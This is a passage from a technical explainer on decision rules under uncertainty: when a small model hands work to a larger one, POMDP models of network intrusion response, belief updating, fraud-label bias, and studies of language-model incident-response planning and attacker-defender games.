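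Let q be the probability that the larger model is right, E the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer, k the cost of each further step and r the number of steps left. Handing over now costs E + (1 − q)L, and finishing alone costs rk + (1 − p)L. Handing over is cheaper when

p < q − E/L + rk/L

When no steps are left, this reduces to the earlier rule for whether to submit a finished answer. The last term raises the threshold early on, when most of the work remains to be done.

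The formula compares handing over now with never handing over, so it ignores the option of generating a little more and then deciding. The paper's simulation uses 40 steps at a cost of 0.002 each, a handover cost of 0.15, an error cost of 1, and small and large models that succeed 60 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. The formula's first threshold is 0.828, which is above the initial probability of 0.60, and the small model hands over 62 percent of tasks at the first step. Backward induction, which accounts for the option to wait, gives thresholds that rise from only 0.02 to 0.08 during the work, then jump to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence can arrive.

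| Rule | Tasks handed over | Accuracy | Computing cost | Total cost, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Formula above | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Backward induction | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

Accuracy can exceed that of the larger model only because the simulated larger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

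The theory assumes that the signals are independent and follow the same distribution, given whether the answer will be right. The paper acknowledges that this is false for real text, where neighboring words are closely related. In a simulation that treated correlated signals as independent, the lowest total cost was 0.158, compared with 0.153 for independent signals of the same kind. A simpler rule, which hands over as soon as one signal is bad enough, cost 0.166 on the correlated signals.

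The paper also shows that if the small model applies the formula's threshold to an estimate p̂ instead of the true posterior p, its expected extra cost is at most L times the average of |p̂ − p|. This is because an error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between p̂ and p. The extra expected cost of the wrong choice is then L times the distance from p to the threshold, which is at most L|p̂ − p|.

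The paper concludes from this that improving the probabilities matters more than improving the decision rule. The bound is correct but doesn't support so general a conclusion, because it measures the loss against the same formula with perfect probabilities, not against the best stopping rule. In the simulation, both rules in the last two rows of the table had perfect probabilities, and the better rule cut the total cost by 23 percent. Bad probabilities also do harm. When 30 percent of the tasks that would fail showed the signals of success, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the small model handed over fewer tasks when it should have handed over more.

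The paper tests the idea on only one pair of real models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, using 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3 percent of the tasks and the large one 80.9 percent. Switching from the small model to the large one partway through an answer reached 74.7 percent accuracy with slightly fewer generated tokens (pieces of text) than the small model used alone. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding reached about the same accuracy but took 41 percent more tokens than the small model alone. These counts give tokens from both models the same weight and leave out the text that the large model has to read when it takes over. The real saving over the small model alone is therefore doubtful, although stopping a failing answer early clearly avoids some waste.

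The test used one constant threshold, selected from a range of values on the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether backward induction helps in practice. A model that hands over early also relies on its weakest estimates of the probability of success. Near the start, these estimates were hardly better than chance at ranking successful answers above failed ones (0.51, where 0.5 is chance), and the score reached 0.76 only at the end.

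The larger model solved 96 percent of the tasks that the smaller one got right but only 56 percent of those it got wrong, which violates the formula's assumption that the two models succeed independently. If q₁ and q₀ are these rates, the threshold for a finished answer becomes (q₀ − E/L) / (1 + q₀ − q₁). When a handover costs 0.15 times as much as an error, the threshold is 0.68 instead of 0.66, a negligible change. When it costs 0.4 times as much, the threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.26, and a model using the simpler formula would hand over many tasks that it should finish itself.

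## Decisions that depend on the whole history

In the examples so far, watching a machine had no effect on it, but most real responses do have an effect. An administrator who finds an intruder removes it, which makes the machine safer a minute later. Blocking an address stops its traffic and leaves the detector nothing to examine, so the defender may never learn whether the block was right. Because an action can change both the state and what the defender sees next, the action with the lowest expected cost now may lead to high-cost decisions later.

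Suppose that the address belongs to a customer's machine, and that in each minute an intruder takes over a benign machine with probability 0.02. The administrator always removes any intruder. Every minute, the defender chooses an action and incurs the cost in the original table.

### The parts of the model

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model of repeated decisions about a state that the decision maker can't see directly. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compares it to a frog jumping between lily pads in a fog. Before each jump, the frog has to work out which pad it is on from imperfect clues, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process it always knows.

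The model has these parts:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| States | Benign or attacking |
| Actions | Do nothing, call or block |
| Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | After doing nothing or blocking, an attacking machine stays attacking and a benign one becomes attacking with probability 0.02. After a call, the probability of attack a minute later is 0.02 whatever the state was. |
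| Observations: the probability of each observation, given the new state and the action | After doing nothing or calling, an alert has probability 0.8 if the machine is attacking and 0.1 if it is benign. After blocking, there is no observation. |
| Costs | The original cost table, charged every minute |
| Starting belief | A 0.05 probability of attack |
| Horizon or discount | A fixed number of minutes, or a factor γ below 1 that shrinks the cost of each later minute |

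The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that once we know the current state and the action, earlier events don't help us predict the next state or observation.

Realistic models are much larger. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) models an attack on a network that controls two water tanks. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run industrial processes.) The state records which of five stages the attacker has reached on each of three computers, whether each tank's process is normal or corrupted, and the attacker's last action. This gives 7,500 combinations. The defender sees only counts of data packets, which also vary during normal operation, and has seven actions: watch, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two processes, or reset everything. A reset removes the attacker but can interrupt production.

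### Updating the belief

The *belief state* is the posterior over the current state given the whole history of observations and actions. With two states, it can be described by a single number, the probability of attack. Updating it takes two steps.

The *prediction* step accounts for what may have changed since the last observation. If the belief is 0.05 and the defender does nothing, the probability of attack a minute later is

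0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

The *correction* step applies Bayes' theorem to the new observation. After an alert, the belief is

0.8 × 0.069 / (0.8 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.931) = 0.0552 / 0.1483 = 0.372

If the minute is quiet, it is 0.2 × 0.069 / (0.2 × 0.069 + 0.9 × 0.931) = 0.016. For any number of states, the new belief b′ after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

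The sum is the prediction, and the denominator is the total probability of the observation.

The last observation is a poor summary of the history. In each of these three histories, the defender starts at 0.05, and the second minute ends with an alert:

| First minute | Action taken | Second minute | Belief | Cheapest action if this is the last minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Do nothing | Alert | 0.833 | Block |
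| Quiet | Do nothing | Alert | 0.229 | Call |
| Alert | Call | Alert | 0.140 | Call |

The observations in the top and bottom rows are identical, but the beliefs differ because in the bottom row the administrator has just removed any intruder, so the new alert is probably false. A defender who logs alerts but not responses can't tell these cases apart.

During a block, the defender gets no new observations and can only apply the prediction step. If the defender blocks at a belief of 0.833 and keeps updating it for an hour, the belief rises to 0.95. All of the increase comes from the assumed takeover rate, and if that rate is wrong, nothing that happens during the block will correct it.

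### Why the belief is enough

The history grows every minute, but the belief stays one number (or one list of numbers). Replacing the history with the belief loses no information that matters for future costs. Monahan credits Striebel with proving this for a wide class of control problems, at about the time that Åström (1965) formulated the finite-horizon problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) based an algorithm for finding the best policy on the state probabilities.

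The proof works backward from the end. In the last minute, the expected cost of an action a is the sum of b(s) × C(a, s) over all states s, so two histories with the same belief give every action the same expected cost. They therefore have the same best action and minimum cost.

If the claim holds with n − 1 minutes left, it also holds with n minutes left. The immediate expected cost depends only on the belief and the action. So does the probability of each next observation, because the Markov assumption rules out any other influence from the past. The update formula gives the next belief from the current belief, the action and the observation. The minimum cost from then on depends only on that next belief, because the claim holds with n − 1 minutes left. The calculation is therefore the same for both histories. Repeating this step extends the claim to any finite horizon.

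*Introduction*, a chapter of lecture notes on POMDPs, proves the same thing by writing one calculation over histories and another over beliefs, then showing that they give the same result. It also notes that the belief doesn't depend on the policy. Two defenders who have seen and done the same things should hold the same belief, even if they plan to act differently later.

The result depends on the Markov assumption, which fails when, for example, a harmless backup job sets off the detector minute after minute. The usual fix is to split the state, here into "benign with a backup running" and "benign without one". Each split makes the model more accurate but adds another probability to the belief.

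### This minute's cost and later costs

Let Jₙ(b) be the lowest expected total cost with n minutes left, starting from belief b, and let J₀(b) = 0. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

Jₙ(b) = minₐ { Σₛ b(s) C(a, s) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) Jₙ₋₁(b′) }

Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o. The first sum is the expected cost from the one-shot rule. The second is the expected future cost, and it is the only difference between the two methods.

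If no action affects the state or the observations, the future cost is the same for every action and drops out. The one-shot rule is then right every minute, however quickly the state changes. In the example, calling and blocking do have such effects. This is what the equation gives with two minutes left and no discount:

| Belief | Action | This minute | Next minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
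| 0.05 | Do nothing | 5.00 | 2.67 | 7.67 |
| 0.05 | Call | 5.50 | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| 0.05 | Block | 28.50 | 5.69 | 34.19 |
| 0.70 | Do nothing | 70.00 | 4.32 | 74.32 |
| 0.70 | Call | 12.00 | 1.13 | 13.13 |
| 0.70 | Block | 9.00 | 8.82 | 17.82 |

The one-shot rule selects the wrong action at both beliefs. At a belief of 0.05, it selects doing nothing. Calling is better because it removes any intruder before the next minute. At 0.70, the rule selects blocking, which lowers the immediate cost by 3 but raises later costs by 7.69.

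About half of that later cost arises because the detector cannot examine a blocked machine's traffic. If it could, the defender would know more when choosing the next action, and the expected cost of the next minute would fall from 8.82 to 4.32. Blocking would then have a total cost of 13.32, nearly as low as calling.

The thresholds move as the horizon grows:

| Minutes left | Do nothing below | Block above |
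|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.823 |

(I wouldn't extend this table to a whole year. The model charges nothing for blocking an attacker and never lets an attacker leave, so over a long enough period the cheapest policy is to block the customer forever. That is a fault in the costs and transitions, which a one-minute decision doesn't reveal.)

Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa studied a case in which expelling a member of a network is permanent. An honest member brings the operator a gain g in each period and a malicious one causes a loss ℓ, but the operator never observes either amount. An honest member leaves voluntarily with probability λ in each period. The one-step rule keeps a member if the expected gain in the next period is positive. When g and ℓ are equal, it expels anyone who is more likely malicious than honest.

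They also tried an "optimistic" rule that assumes the member's type will become known after one more period. Keeping a malicious member then costs ℓ once, while keeping an honest one brings g for 1/λ periods on average. If λ is 0.01, the rule expels a member only when the probability of malice is above 0.99. The assumption is too optimistic, but the one-step rule, which treats expelling an honest member as losing a single period's gain, almost always lost more in their simulations.

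### What blocking does to the records

The Bellman equation takes the probabilities as known. A defender who estimates them from past cases has another problem, because blocking also removes cases from the records.

Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains how this affects fraud detection at the online payments company Stripe. In his example, a model blocks every payment with a fraud score above 50. A year later, engineers train a new model in the same way on newer data, and it performs much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the old model, which has been blocking the frauds needed for training the new one, though fraudsters may also have adapted.

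His remedy is to let through a small random share of the suspicious payments and record which ones prove fraudulent. Suppose that 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and the company lets 5 percent of them through. If 4,000 of those 5,000 payments prove fraudulent, about 80,000 of the 100,000 probably would have. If another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, the model identifies 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent. In training, each payment let through at random has a weight of 20, because it represents 20 similar payments.

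Letting fraud through costs money, so Manapat would let through more payments from just above the cutoff, where the outcome is most uncertain, and very few from the top of the scale. The weight of each payment let through is then one divided by the probability of letting it through.

Fraud records have gaps besides those caused by blocking. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) illustrates them with 10,000 frauds in a card network. The network declines 4,000 of them and never learns that they were frauds. Nobody reports another 2,000, and reports of 1,500 arrive too late for training. About 200 of the remaining 2,500 have the wrong label, which leaves about 2,300 correctly labeled frauds. Dhama proposes estimating the probability that a case passes each stage, then combining weights of this kind with a model of the missing outcomes. When one of these probabilities is close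 to zero, the weights become very large. If the network always declines a type of payment, there are no observed outcomes to weight, so any estimate has to come from the model.

The defender can learn at a lower expected cost by calling the administrator than by leaving the address alone, at least if the administrator is reliable. At a belief of 0.9, leaving the address alone as an experiment adds 87 to the expected cost of blocking it, while calling adds 11. At a belief of 0.65, the increases are 54.5 and 1. A defender can therefore check its blocks by calling about a random share of the addresses it would otherwise block. This adds only modestly to the expected cost, especially for addresses near the threshold.

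### Why the minimum cost is made of straight lines

A plan for two minutes specifies an action now and an action for each possible observation. In the example there are 21 plans: nine that begin by doing nothing, nine that begin with a call and three that begin with a block, after which there is nothing to observe. Only three of the 21 are ever the best:

| Plan | Total cost if benign now | Total cost if attacking now |
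|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, then call only on an alert | 1.13 | 132.00 |
| Call, then call again only on an alert | 6.13 | 16.13 |
| Block for both minutes | 59.40 | 0 |

This cost table is like the original, but with plans in place of actions. For the plan in the top row, an attack costs 100 in the first minute. In the second minute, it costs 15 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2, which adds an expected cost of 32.

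As with the plans for watching, each plan's expected cost is a straight line in b, and the minimum cost is the lower envelope of those lines. With finitely many actions, observations and minutes, there are finitely many plans, so the envelope has finitely many straight pieces. It is also concave, because the minimum of several straight lines can only bend downward. Smallwood and Sondik proved this for any finite number of states, though their function is convex because they maximized payoffs instead of minimizing costs.

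The lecture notes *Finite State Space Problems* prove the same result by backward induction. The proof works because the Bellman equation multiplies the future cost by the probability of the observation, which cancels the division by that probability in the update formula. Without this cancellation, the straight lines could become curves.

Because the minimum cost is concave, free evidence can't raise it, just as with a single look. In the one-shot problem, each action had one line, so the beliefs at which it had the lowest expected cost formed a single range. But in a POMDP an action can begin many plans, each with its own line, so the beliefs at which the action is best may form several separate ranges. Monahan warns that simple threshold policies usually stop being optimal when observations are imperfect, even in some models with two states. The example above has simple thresholds, but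 a defender shouldn't assume them without doing the calculation.

### How hard the calculation is

The number of plans grows extremely fast. The example has 21 plans for two minutes, 903 for three and more than 1.6 million for four. In general, if there are m plans for the remaining time, K actions and O observations, adding one period gives up to K × mᴼ plans.

Most of them are useless, so algorithms discard every line that is never the lowest before adding another period. In the example, only three lines remain at two minutes and again at three, so each step requires comparing 21 plans. Smallwood and Sondik outlined an algorithm for finding the useful lines, and *A corrected and improved computational scheme for finite horizon partially observable Markov* (1991) later corrected it. Discarding lines helps a great deal in some problems, but in others a huge number remain.

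Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the difficulty lies in the problem itself rather than in a particular algorithm. When the decision maker can see the state, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the state is partly hidden, the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that probably no program can carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

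Finding the best policy is easier when the search is limited to policies with short descriptions, but it is still hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this version of the problem in a lower complexity class that still contains all of NP.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that when there is no final period, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves a required result, with or without a discount. With a discount, a defender can still come very close to the best policy by ignoring the distant future. If γ is 0.95 and no minute costs more than 100, everything after the first 200 minutes adds at most 0.07 to the total.

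### Practical approximations

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) surveys ways to find nearly optimal policies when there are too many states to solve the problem exactly.

The crudest shortcut is to act as if the most probable state were certain. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa note that several earlier intrusion-response systems did this, and they reject it for problems with only two hidden states. It makes the same mistake as acting on a label. At a belief of 0.372, the defender would treat the machine as benign and do nothing.

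*Point-based methods* keep the belief but find the best plan for only a limited set of its possible values. They store the best line at each chosen belief, so the number of lines can't exceed the number of chosen beliefs. In the example, the beliefs 0.02, 0.2 and 0.9 are enough to recover all three lines, for both two and three minutes. With thousands of states no small set will do so well, and the quality of the result depends on choosing beliefs that the decision maker is likely to reach. Every line is the cost of a real plan, so the calculated cost may be above the true minimum but is never below it.

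*Particle filters* approximate the belief when there are many states. The program keeps a sample of possible states, called particles. For example, it might have 1,000 particles, with 50 attacking and 950 benign. In the prediction step, the program moves each particle at random according to the transition probabilities, so about 19 of the benign ones become attacking. After an alert, it gives each attacking particle a weight of 0.8 and each benign one a weight of 0.1. The 69 attacking particles then have 37 percent of the total weight, which matches the exact update. The program draws a new sample in proportion to the weights and repeats the process.

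The program may miss a rare state with a very high cost. If a state has a probability of 0.001 and the program uses 100 particles, there is a 90 percent chance that no particle represents it. If doing nothing in that state would cost 10,000, the estimate then omits 10 from the expected cost of doing nothing, which is more than the cost of a call.

*Lookahead* avoids preparing for beliefs that never occur. The program starts from the current belief, considers the next few actions and observations, chooses an action, and repeats the search after the next observation. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa searched four and eight steps ahead, and the eight-step search was only slightly better. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the depth of the search, and ten minutes of the running example already contain nearly 10 million sequences of actions and observations. Instead of searching them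 all, the program can simulate a sample of them and spend most of the computation on the actions that look promising.

A program can also learn a policy directly, without solving the Bellman equation. Le and Stadler use proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error in a simulator. In one version, the policy's input is an estimate of the state from a particle filter; in the other, it is a simplified input based on recent observations, which avoids the work of tracking a belief. A policy whose input covers only a short window cannot take earlier events into account. With a one-minute window, for example, the defender would have to respond in the same way to all three histories that ended in an alert, although the beliefs they led to ranged from 0.140 to 0.833.

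### When naming the class comes last

Classification can be a sequential problem if the decision maker chooses what evidence to collect. Wu, Ahmadi and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a doctor who must find out which of several diseases a patient has. Each test or treatment has a cost and may change the patient's condition. The doctor can't observe the disease directly and must infer it from the patient's reactions, whose expected pattern differs between diseases.

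The belief consists of a probability for each disease. When the probability of disease i reaches a required level λᵢ, the doctor diagnoses that disease and the process ends. Each level must be above 0.5 so that two diseases can't qualify at once. The aim is to maximize the probability of reaching a diagnosis within H steps and a total budget of D. Wu and colleagues also allow constraints on what happens before the process ends, such as requiring a robot to identify an object without colliding with it.

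Here the policy depends on the amount already spent and the time, as well as the belief. A doctor who is 80 percent sure and has money for three more tests may choose differently from one who is equally sure but can afford only one. The exact method lists every combination of belief, spending and time that the doctor could reach, stopping at a diagnosis or when the time or money runs out. It gives each diagnosis a value of 1 and each failure a value of 0, then works backward to find the action at each point with the best chance of success.

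That list grows exponentially with H, so Wu and colleagues also propose a sampling method. The program tries each action once in simulation, then keeps choosing the action with the highest score

average success so far + √(2 ln n / Nₐ)

where n is the number of samples so far and Nₐ is the number that used action a. The square root is a bonus for actions the program has rarely tried, so an unlucky first result doesn't eliminate a good test.

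The defender's detector illustrates such a rule. Suppose that the state is fixed, the probability of attack starts at 0.5, and the defender may name a class only with 95 percent confidence. Two alerts raise the probability to 0.985 and two quiet minutes lower it to 0.047, so either result is enough to name a class. One of each gives 0.64, which is not enough. The defender has a 75 percent chance of reaching a conclusion in two minutes. A third minute doesn't improve that chance, because it can only move the probability from 0.64 to 0.93 or 0.28, and neither meets the 95 percent requirement.

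Wu and colleagues' objective differs from minimizing expected cost. It treats all diagnoses within the budget as equally good, whatever their cost, and it takes the required confidence as given, although the costs of acting on a wrong diagnosis should determine it. It also doesn't specify what to do if the budget runs out before the defender reaches that confidence. In the small case this happens a quarter of the time, and the defender still has to act. With the original cost table and a belief of 0.64, blocking has an expected cost of 10.8 and calling 11.4, so the defender should block despite never being confident enough to diagnose the address as an attacker.

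## Tests of sequential decisions in intrusion response

To use a POMDP, a defender has to know how often alerts occur with and without an intruder, and few companies would allow attacks on a working network to measure this. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm instead use a replica, which runs the same kinds of software as the real network on virtual machines, with scripts in place of users and attackers. They record traffic on the replica, build a fast simulator from the recordings, train a policy in the simulator, and test it on the replica.

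### When to take the next step

The first study in Hammar's thesis, joint work with Rolf Stadler, gives the defender up to three steps in a fixed order:

| Steps left | Next step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Revoke certificates | Recovers accounts the attacker may have taken over |
| 2 | Block flagged addresses | Drops traffic from addresses the detector has flagged |
| 1 | Block the gateway | Stops all incoming traffic |

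The defender decides only when to take the next step. An intrusion starts with probability 0.01 in each 30-second period, so it starts after about 50 minutes on average. The defender earns 1 for each period of normal service, loses 10 for each period of waiting during an intrusion, and earns 50 for stopping the intrusion. If stopping an attacker takes several steps, the model divides the 10 and the 50 by the number of steps.

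Hammar proves that under the best policy, the defender takes each step once the probability that an intrusion has begun reaches that step's threshold. The threshold never falls as steps run out, so a defender with three steps left acts at the lowest probability. This is because a needless last step closes the gateway and loses about 100 periods of service on average, compared with one period for a needless early step.

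The theorem requires the loss from waiting during an intrusion to exceed the reward for normal service. With more than one step, it also requires that the possible observations can be ranked so that higher-ranked ones are relatively more likely during an intrusion. Hammar judges from the recorded traffic that this ranking condition is reasonable. It is always easy to meet in a model with only two states, because the defender can rank observations by their likelihood ratios.

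Hammar and Stadler estimated those ratios by counting severe alerts, warnings and login attempts in 21,000 periods on the replica, about a week of traffic. The counts with and without an intrusion mostly overlapped, though high counts were more common during intrusions. A single period therefore provides only weak evidence, and the defender has to accumulate evidence over multiple periods.

The learning algorithm nudges each threshold up or down at random, with equal probability. It simulates one episode with those nudges and one with the opposite nudges, then moves the thresholds toward the settings that gave the better result. After 10,000 rounds, the policies stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely acted before one began, both in simulation and on the replica. They performed almost as well as an ideal defender who knows when the intrusion starts, much better than acting on every alert,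 and better than following the blocking recommendations of Snort, the intrusion detector on the replica.

These policies also beat Shiryaev's rule with a single threshold of 0.75, which Hammar takes as evidence for using several thresholds. But one step is enough to stop the easiest attacker, so in that case both policies have a single threshold and can differ only in its value. Using several thresholds therefore can't explain any advantage against that attacker.

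Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each of three scripted attackers, so each policy fitted the number of steps its attacker needed. They also assumed a high rate of intrusions. If intrusions were much rarer, the defender might take much longer to reach the same belief from the detector's overlapping counts.

### Resetting computers in a water plant

One probability is enough when an intrusion has only one stage. The industrial network that Le and Stadler studied has 7,500 states, and the defender has to decide which computer or process to reset as well as when. Their costs, charged every 30 seconds, are:

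| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computer not yet scanned by the attacker | 0 |
| Computer scanned | 0.2 |
| Computer broken into | 1.5 |
| Computer inspected for a way to control the tanks | 3.5 |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 |
| Reset one computer | 2 |
| Reset one process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

Le and Stadler recorded 14 days of traffic on a replica, or 40,000 periods. Estimating the traffic separately for every combination of state and action would have taken about 100 million periods, or about a century. They therefore assumed that traffic depends only on what the attacker is currently doing. Under this assumption, a computer that the attacker controls but isn't using looks exactly like a clean one.

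They tested three attackers. One heads for the tanks by the shortest route, one explores the network first, and one avoids components that the defender has recently reset. Against each, they compared policies with different inputs. The main policy used a particle filter with 500 particles to estimate the belief state. It then reduced the belief to separate probabilities for each computer, each process and the attacker's last action, which makes 34 numbers instead of 7,500. (The reduction loses some information. If the attacker has broken into exactly one of two computers, the separate probabilities can be the same as if the attacker had broken into both or neither.)

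This policy's costs were close to those of a policy with access to the true state, both in simulation and on the replica. It did somewhat worse on the replica than in simulation, as Le and Stadler expected, because they had trained it on a simplified model.

In simulation, it also consistently beat a rule that compares present expected cost with the cost of a reset. That rule resets a process when the probability of corruption is above 0.3, because the expected cost then exceeds the reset cost of 3 (10 × 0.3 = 3). But it never resets a computer that the attacker has only broken into, even when the break-in is certain, because the break-in's present cost of 1.5 is less than the reset cost of 2. If the attacker goes on to inspect the computer, the cost rises to 3.5 in the next period, and the attacker can then corrupt a tank at a cost of 10 per period. A reset at a cost of 2 would have forced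 the attacker to find, scan and break into the computer again.

The rule also had access to the belief state, so its weakness was that it didn't look ahead. Le and Stadler took its thresholds directly from the reset costs without tuning them, and it might have done better with lower ones.

Two other policies used recent traffic counts instead of a belief. Both had higher and more variable costs than the belief-based policy, and the one given only the latest counts tended to do slightly better than the one given the last four sets. The three older sets can't make the input less informative, because a policy could ignore them, but a longer input is harder to learn from. The counts also leave out the defender's own resets, which the particle filter takes into account.

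Training took about an hour on a laptop processor. The tests used the same three attackers as the training, and a particle filter has to predict how an attacker moves. Le and Stadler didn't study how well the policies work against other attacks or on other network configurations.

### Plans from a language model

The KTH defenders choose from a short list of actions that the researchers programmed in advance. An operator in a real incident has many more options, such as copying a disk for evidence or replacing an obsolete operating system. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) uses a language model to propose the actions.

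Six yes-or-no questions describe the state of a recovery: whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. A language model reads the system logs and current threat information from outside databases, then proposes three candidate actions. For each candidate, it predicts which answers would change to "yes", proposes a further action, and continues until all six answers are "yes". It does this three times per candidate, and the program selects the candidate with the lowest average number of actions. This is a rough version of the Bellman equation in which every action costs 1 and the language model supplies the transitions and the later actions.

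Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on 68,000 incidents paired with responses. They tested it on logs from 25 published incidents and 5 false alarms. Each action added 1 to the recovery time, or 2 if it included unnecessary steps.

| System | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without outside threat information | 14.68 | 4.1% |
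| Without simulated consequences | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The headline improvement of up to 22 percent is over o3, and the improvement over Gemini 2.5, the best of the larger models, is 17 percent. All three models used for comparison date from 2025, so we can't tell from these results how the method compares with current models. Comparing the method with and without simulation of the consequences is more informative, because the simulation cut recovery time by more than a third.

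The plans still waste a lot of time. The paper reports a "percentage" of ineffective actions for each system, but in every row of its results that figure is about 5 lower than the recovery time, so it seems to measure wasted time instead. If so, a typical incident needs about five actions, and the best system takes more than two and a half times as long as necessary.

Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that doesn't reduce the expected time to recovery. They prove that the planning step will avoid such actions if at least one candidate is useful and the model's predictions are accurate enough. The accuracy requirement is strict. Suppose that recovery takes at most 10 actions on average from any state, both in reality and by the model's estimate, and that every useful action shortens the expected recovery by at least one action. For every state and action, the errors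 in the model's predicted probabilities must then sum to less than 1/220, or under half a percentage point.

If each proposed action is independently useless with probability h, all N candidates are useless with probability hᴺ, so adding candidates should quickly reduce the share of useless actions. In the tests, the share fell in a roughly straight line instead. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to using only three simulations per candidate. Differences in difficulty between incidents could also contribute. If the model proposes a useless action 40 percent of the time on half of the incidents and never on the rest, three candidates all fail in 3.2 percent of cases. Applying the formula to the average rate of 20 percent gives only 0.8 percent.

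On two simulated incidents, the language-model method recovered about as quickly as a policy trained with proximal policy optimization. Training that policy took 10 to 20 minutes per incident, while the language model needed no incident-specific training. Hammar and colleagues recommend that a person check most of the model's proposed actions before anyone carries them out.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) treats the same problem as a POMDP. Its agent, which also has 14 billion parameters, estimates the attacker's tactics and predicts the alerts that should follow each action. If the actual alerts are very different, the agent uses GPT-5.2 to improve its estimate of the tactics and plans again.

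On test cases, the agent predicted all six answers correctly 98 percent of the time. It was worse at predicting alerts. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and invented alerts, it scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for four common combinations of attack tactics but only 0.57 for normal activity. Better predictions of the alerts that normal activity produces would help a defender recognize false alarms.

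Recovery was up to 23 percent faster than with the same three rival models, and failure rates were similar. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were superfluous, although it had also helped the agent revise its guesses. Revising the guesses improved results modestly, possibly because most test incidents needed only about five actions.

The agent took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan. Hammar and colleagues warn that ransomware can encrypt systems or spread within a few minutes, so a defender would have to contain the attack before the plan arrived. In the tests of both systems, every useful action had the same cost, so disconnecting one computer would count the same as shutting down the whole network. That is a serious omission for a company that has to keep serving its customers.

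### Attackers who react

So far the defender has had to estimate the probability of an attack. Le and Stadler's third attacker responds to resets by a fixed rule, but a more capable attacker would study the defender's policy and attack when that policy is weakest.

Suppose the defender has no detector. On the attacker's own scale, an attack gains 60 if the defender ignores it and loses 40 if the defender calls an administrator, so attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a call is below 60 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost for the defender, so attacking is worthwhile and attacks become more common. Once attacks come from more than 5.6 percent of addresses, the defender should call an administrator about every address. Attacking is then no longer worthwhile, and the rate falls again. The defender's estimate of the base rate goes out of date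 because acting on it changes how often attackers attack.

In the stable outcome, the defender calls about a random 60 percent of addresses, and attackers make up 5.6 percent of all addresses. Choosing actions at random can't lower the expected cost when the probability of attack is fixed, but it can help against someone who would exploit a predictable choice. The defender can do better by publicly committing to call about slightly more than 60 percent of addresses. Attacking is then no longer worthwhile, and the average cost is about 3 per address. A defender following the one-shot rule would reject this policy, because all calls seem wasteful when there are no attacks.

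The second study in Hammar's thesis models this contest as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The attacker chooses when to start an intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender has seven steps, which begin with revoking certificates and end with closing the gateway. In between, the defender can drop traffic that sets off alerts of four priority levels. The attacker sees everything the defender sees and can calculate the defender's belief.

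The belief update now depends on the attacker's policy, because the chance that an intrusion has just started is no longer constant. Hammar shows that each side's best response again has thresholds, under conditions like those of the first study. The defender acts when the probability of an intrusion is high enough. Against such a defender, the attacker holds off or withdraws when the defender considers an intrusion too likely.

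The program searches for a pair of policies that are good replies to each other by having each side repeatedly learn a best reply to a mixture of the other's past policies. After 500 rounds, neither side could gain much by changing its policy. The attacker did best when the defender's belief was about 0.25. At that level, the defender is uncertain but not suspicious enough to use up all seven steps.

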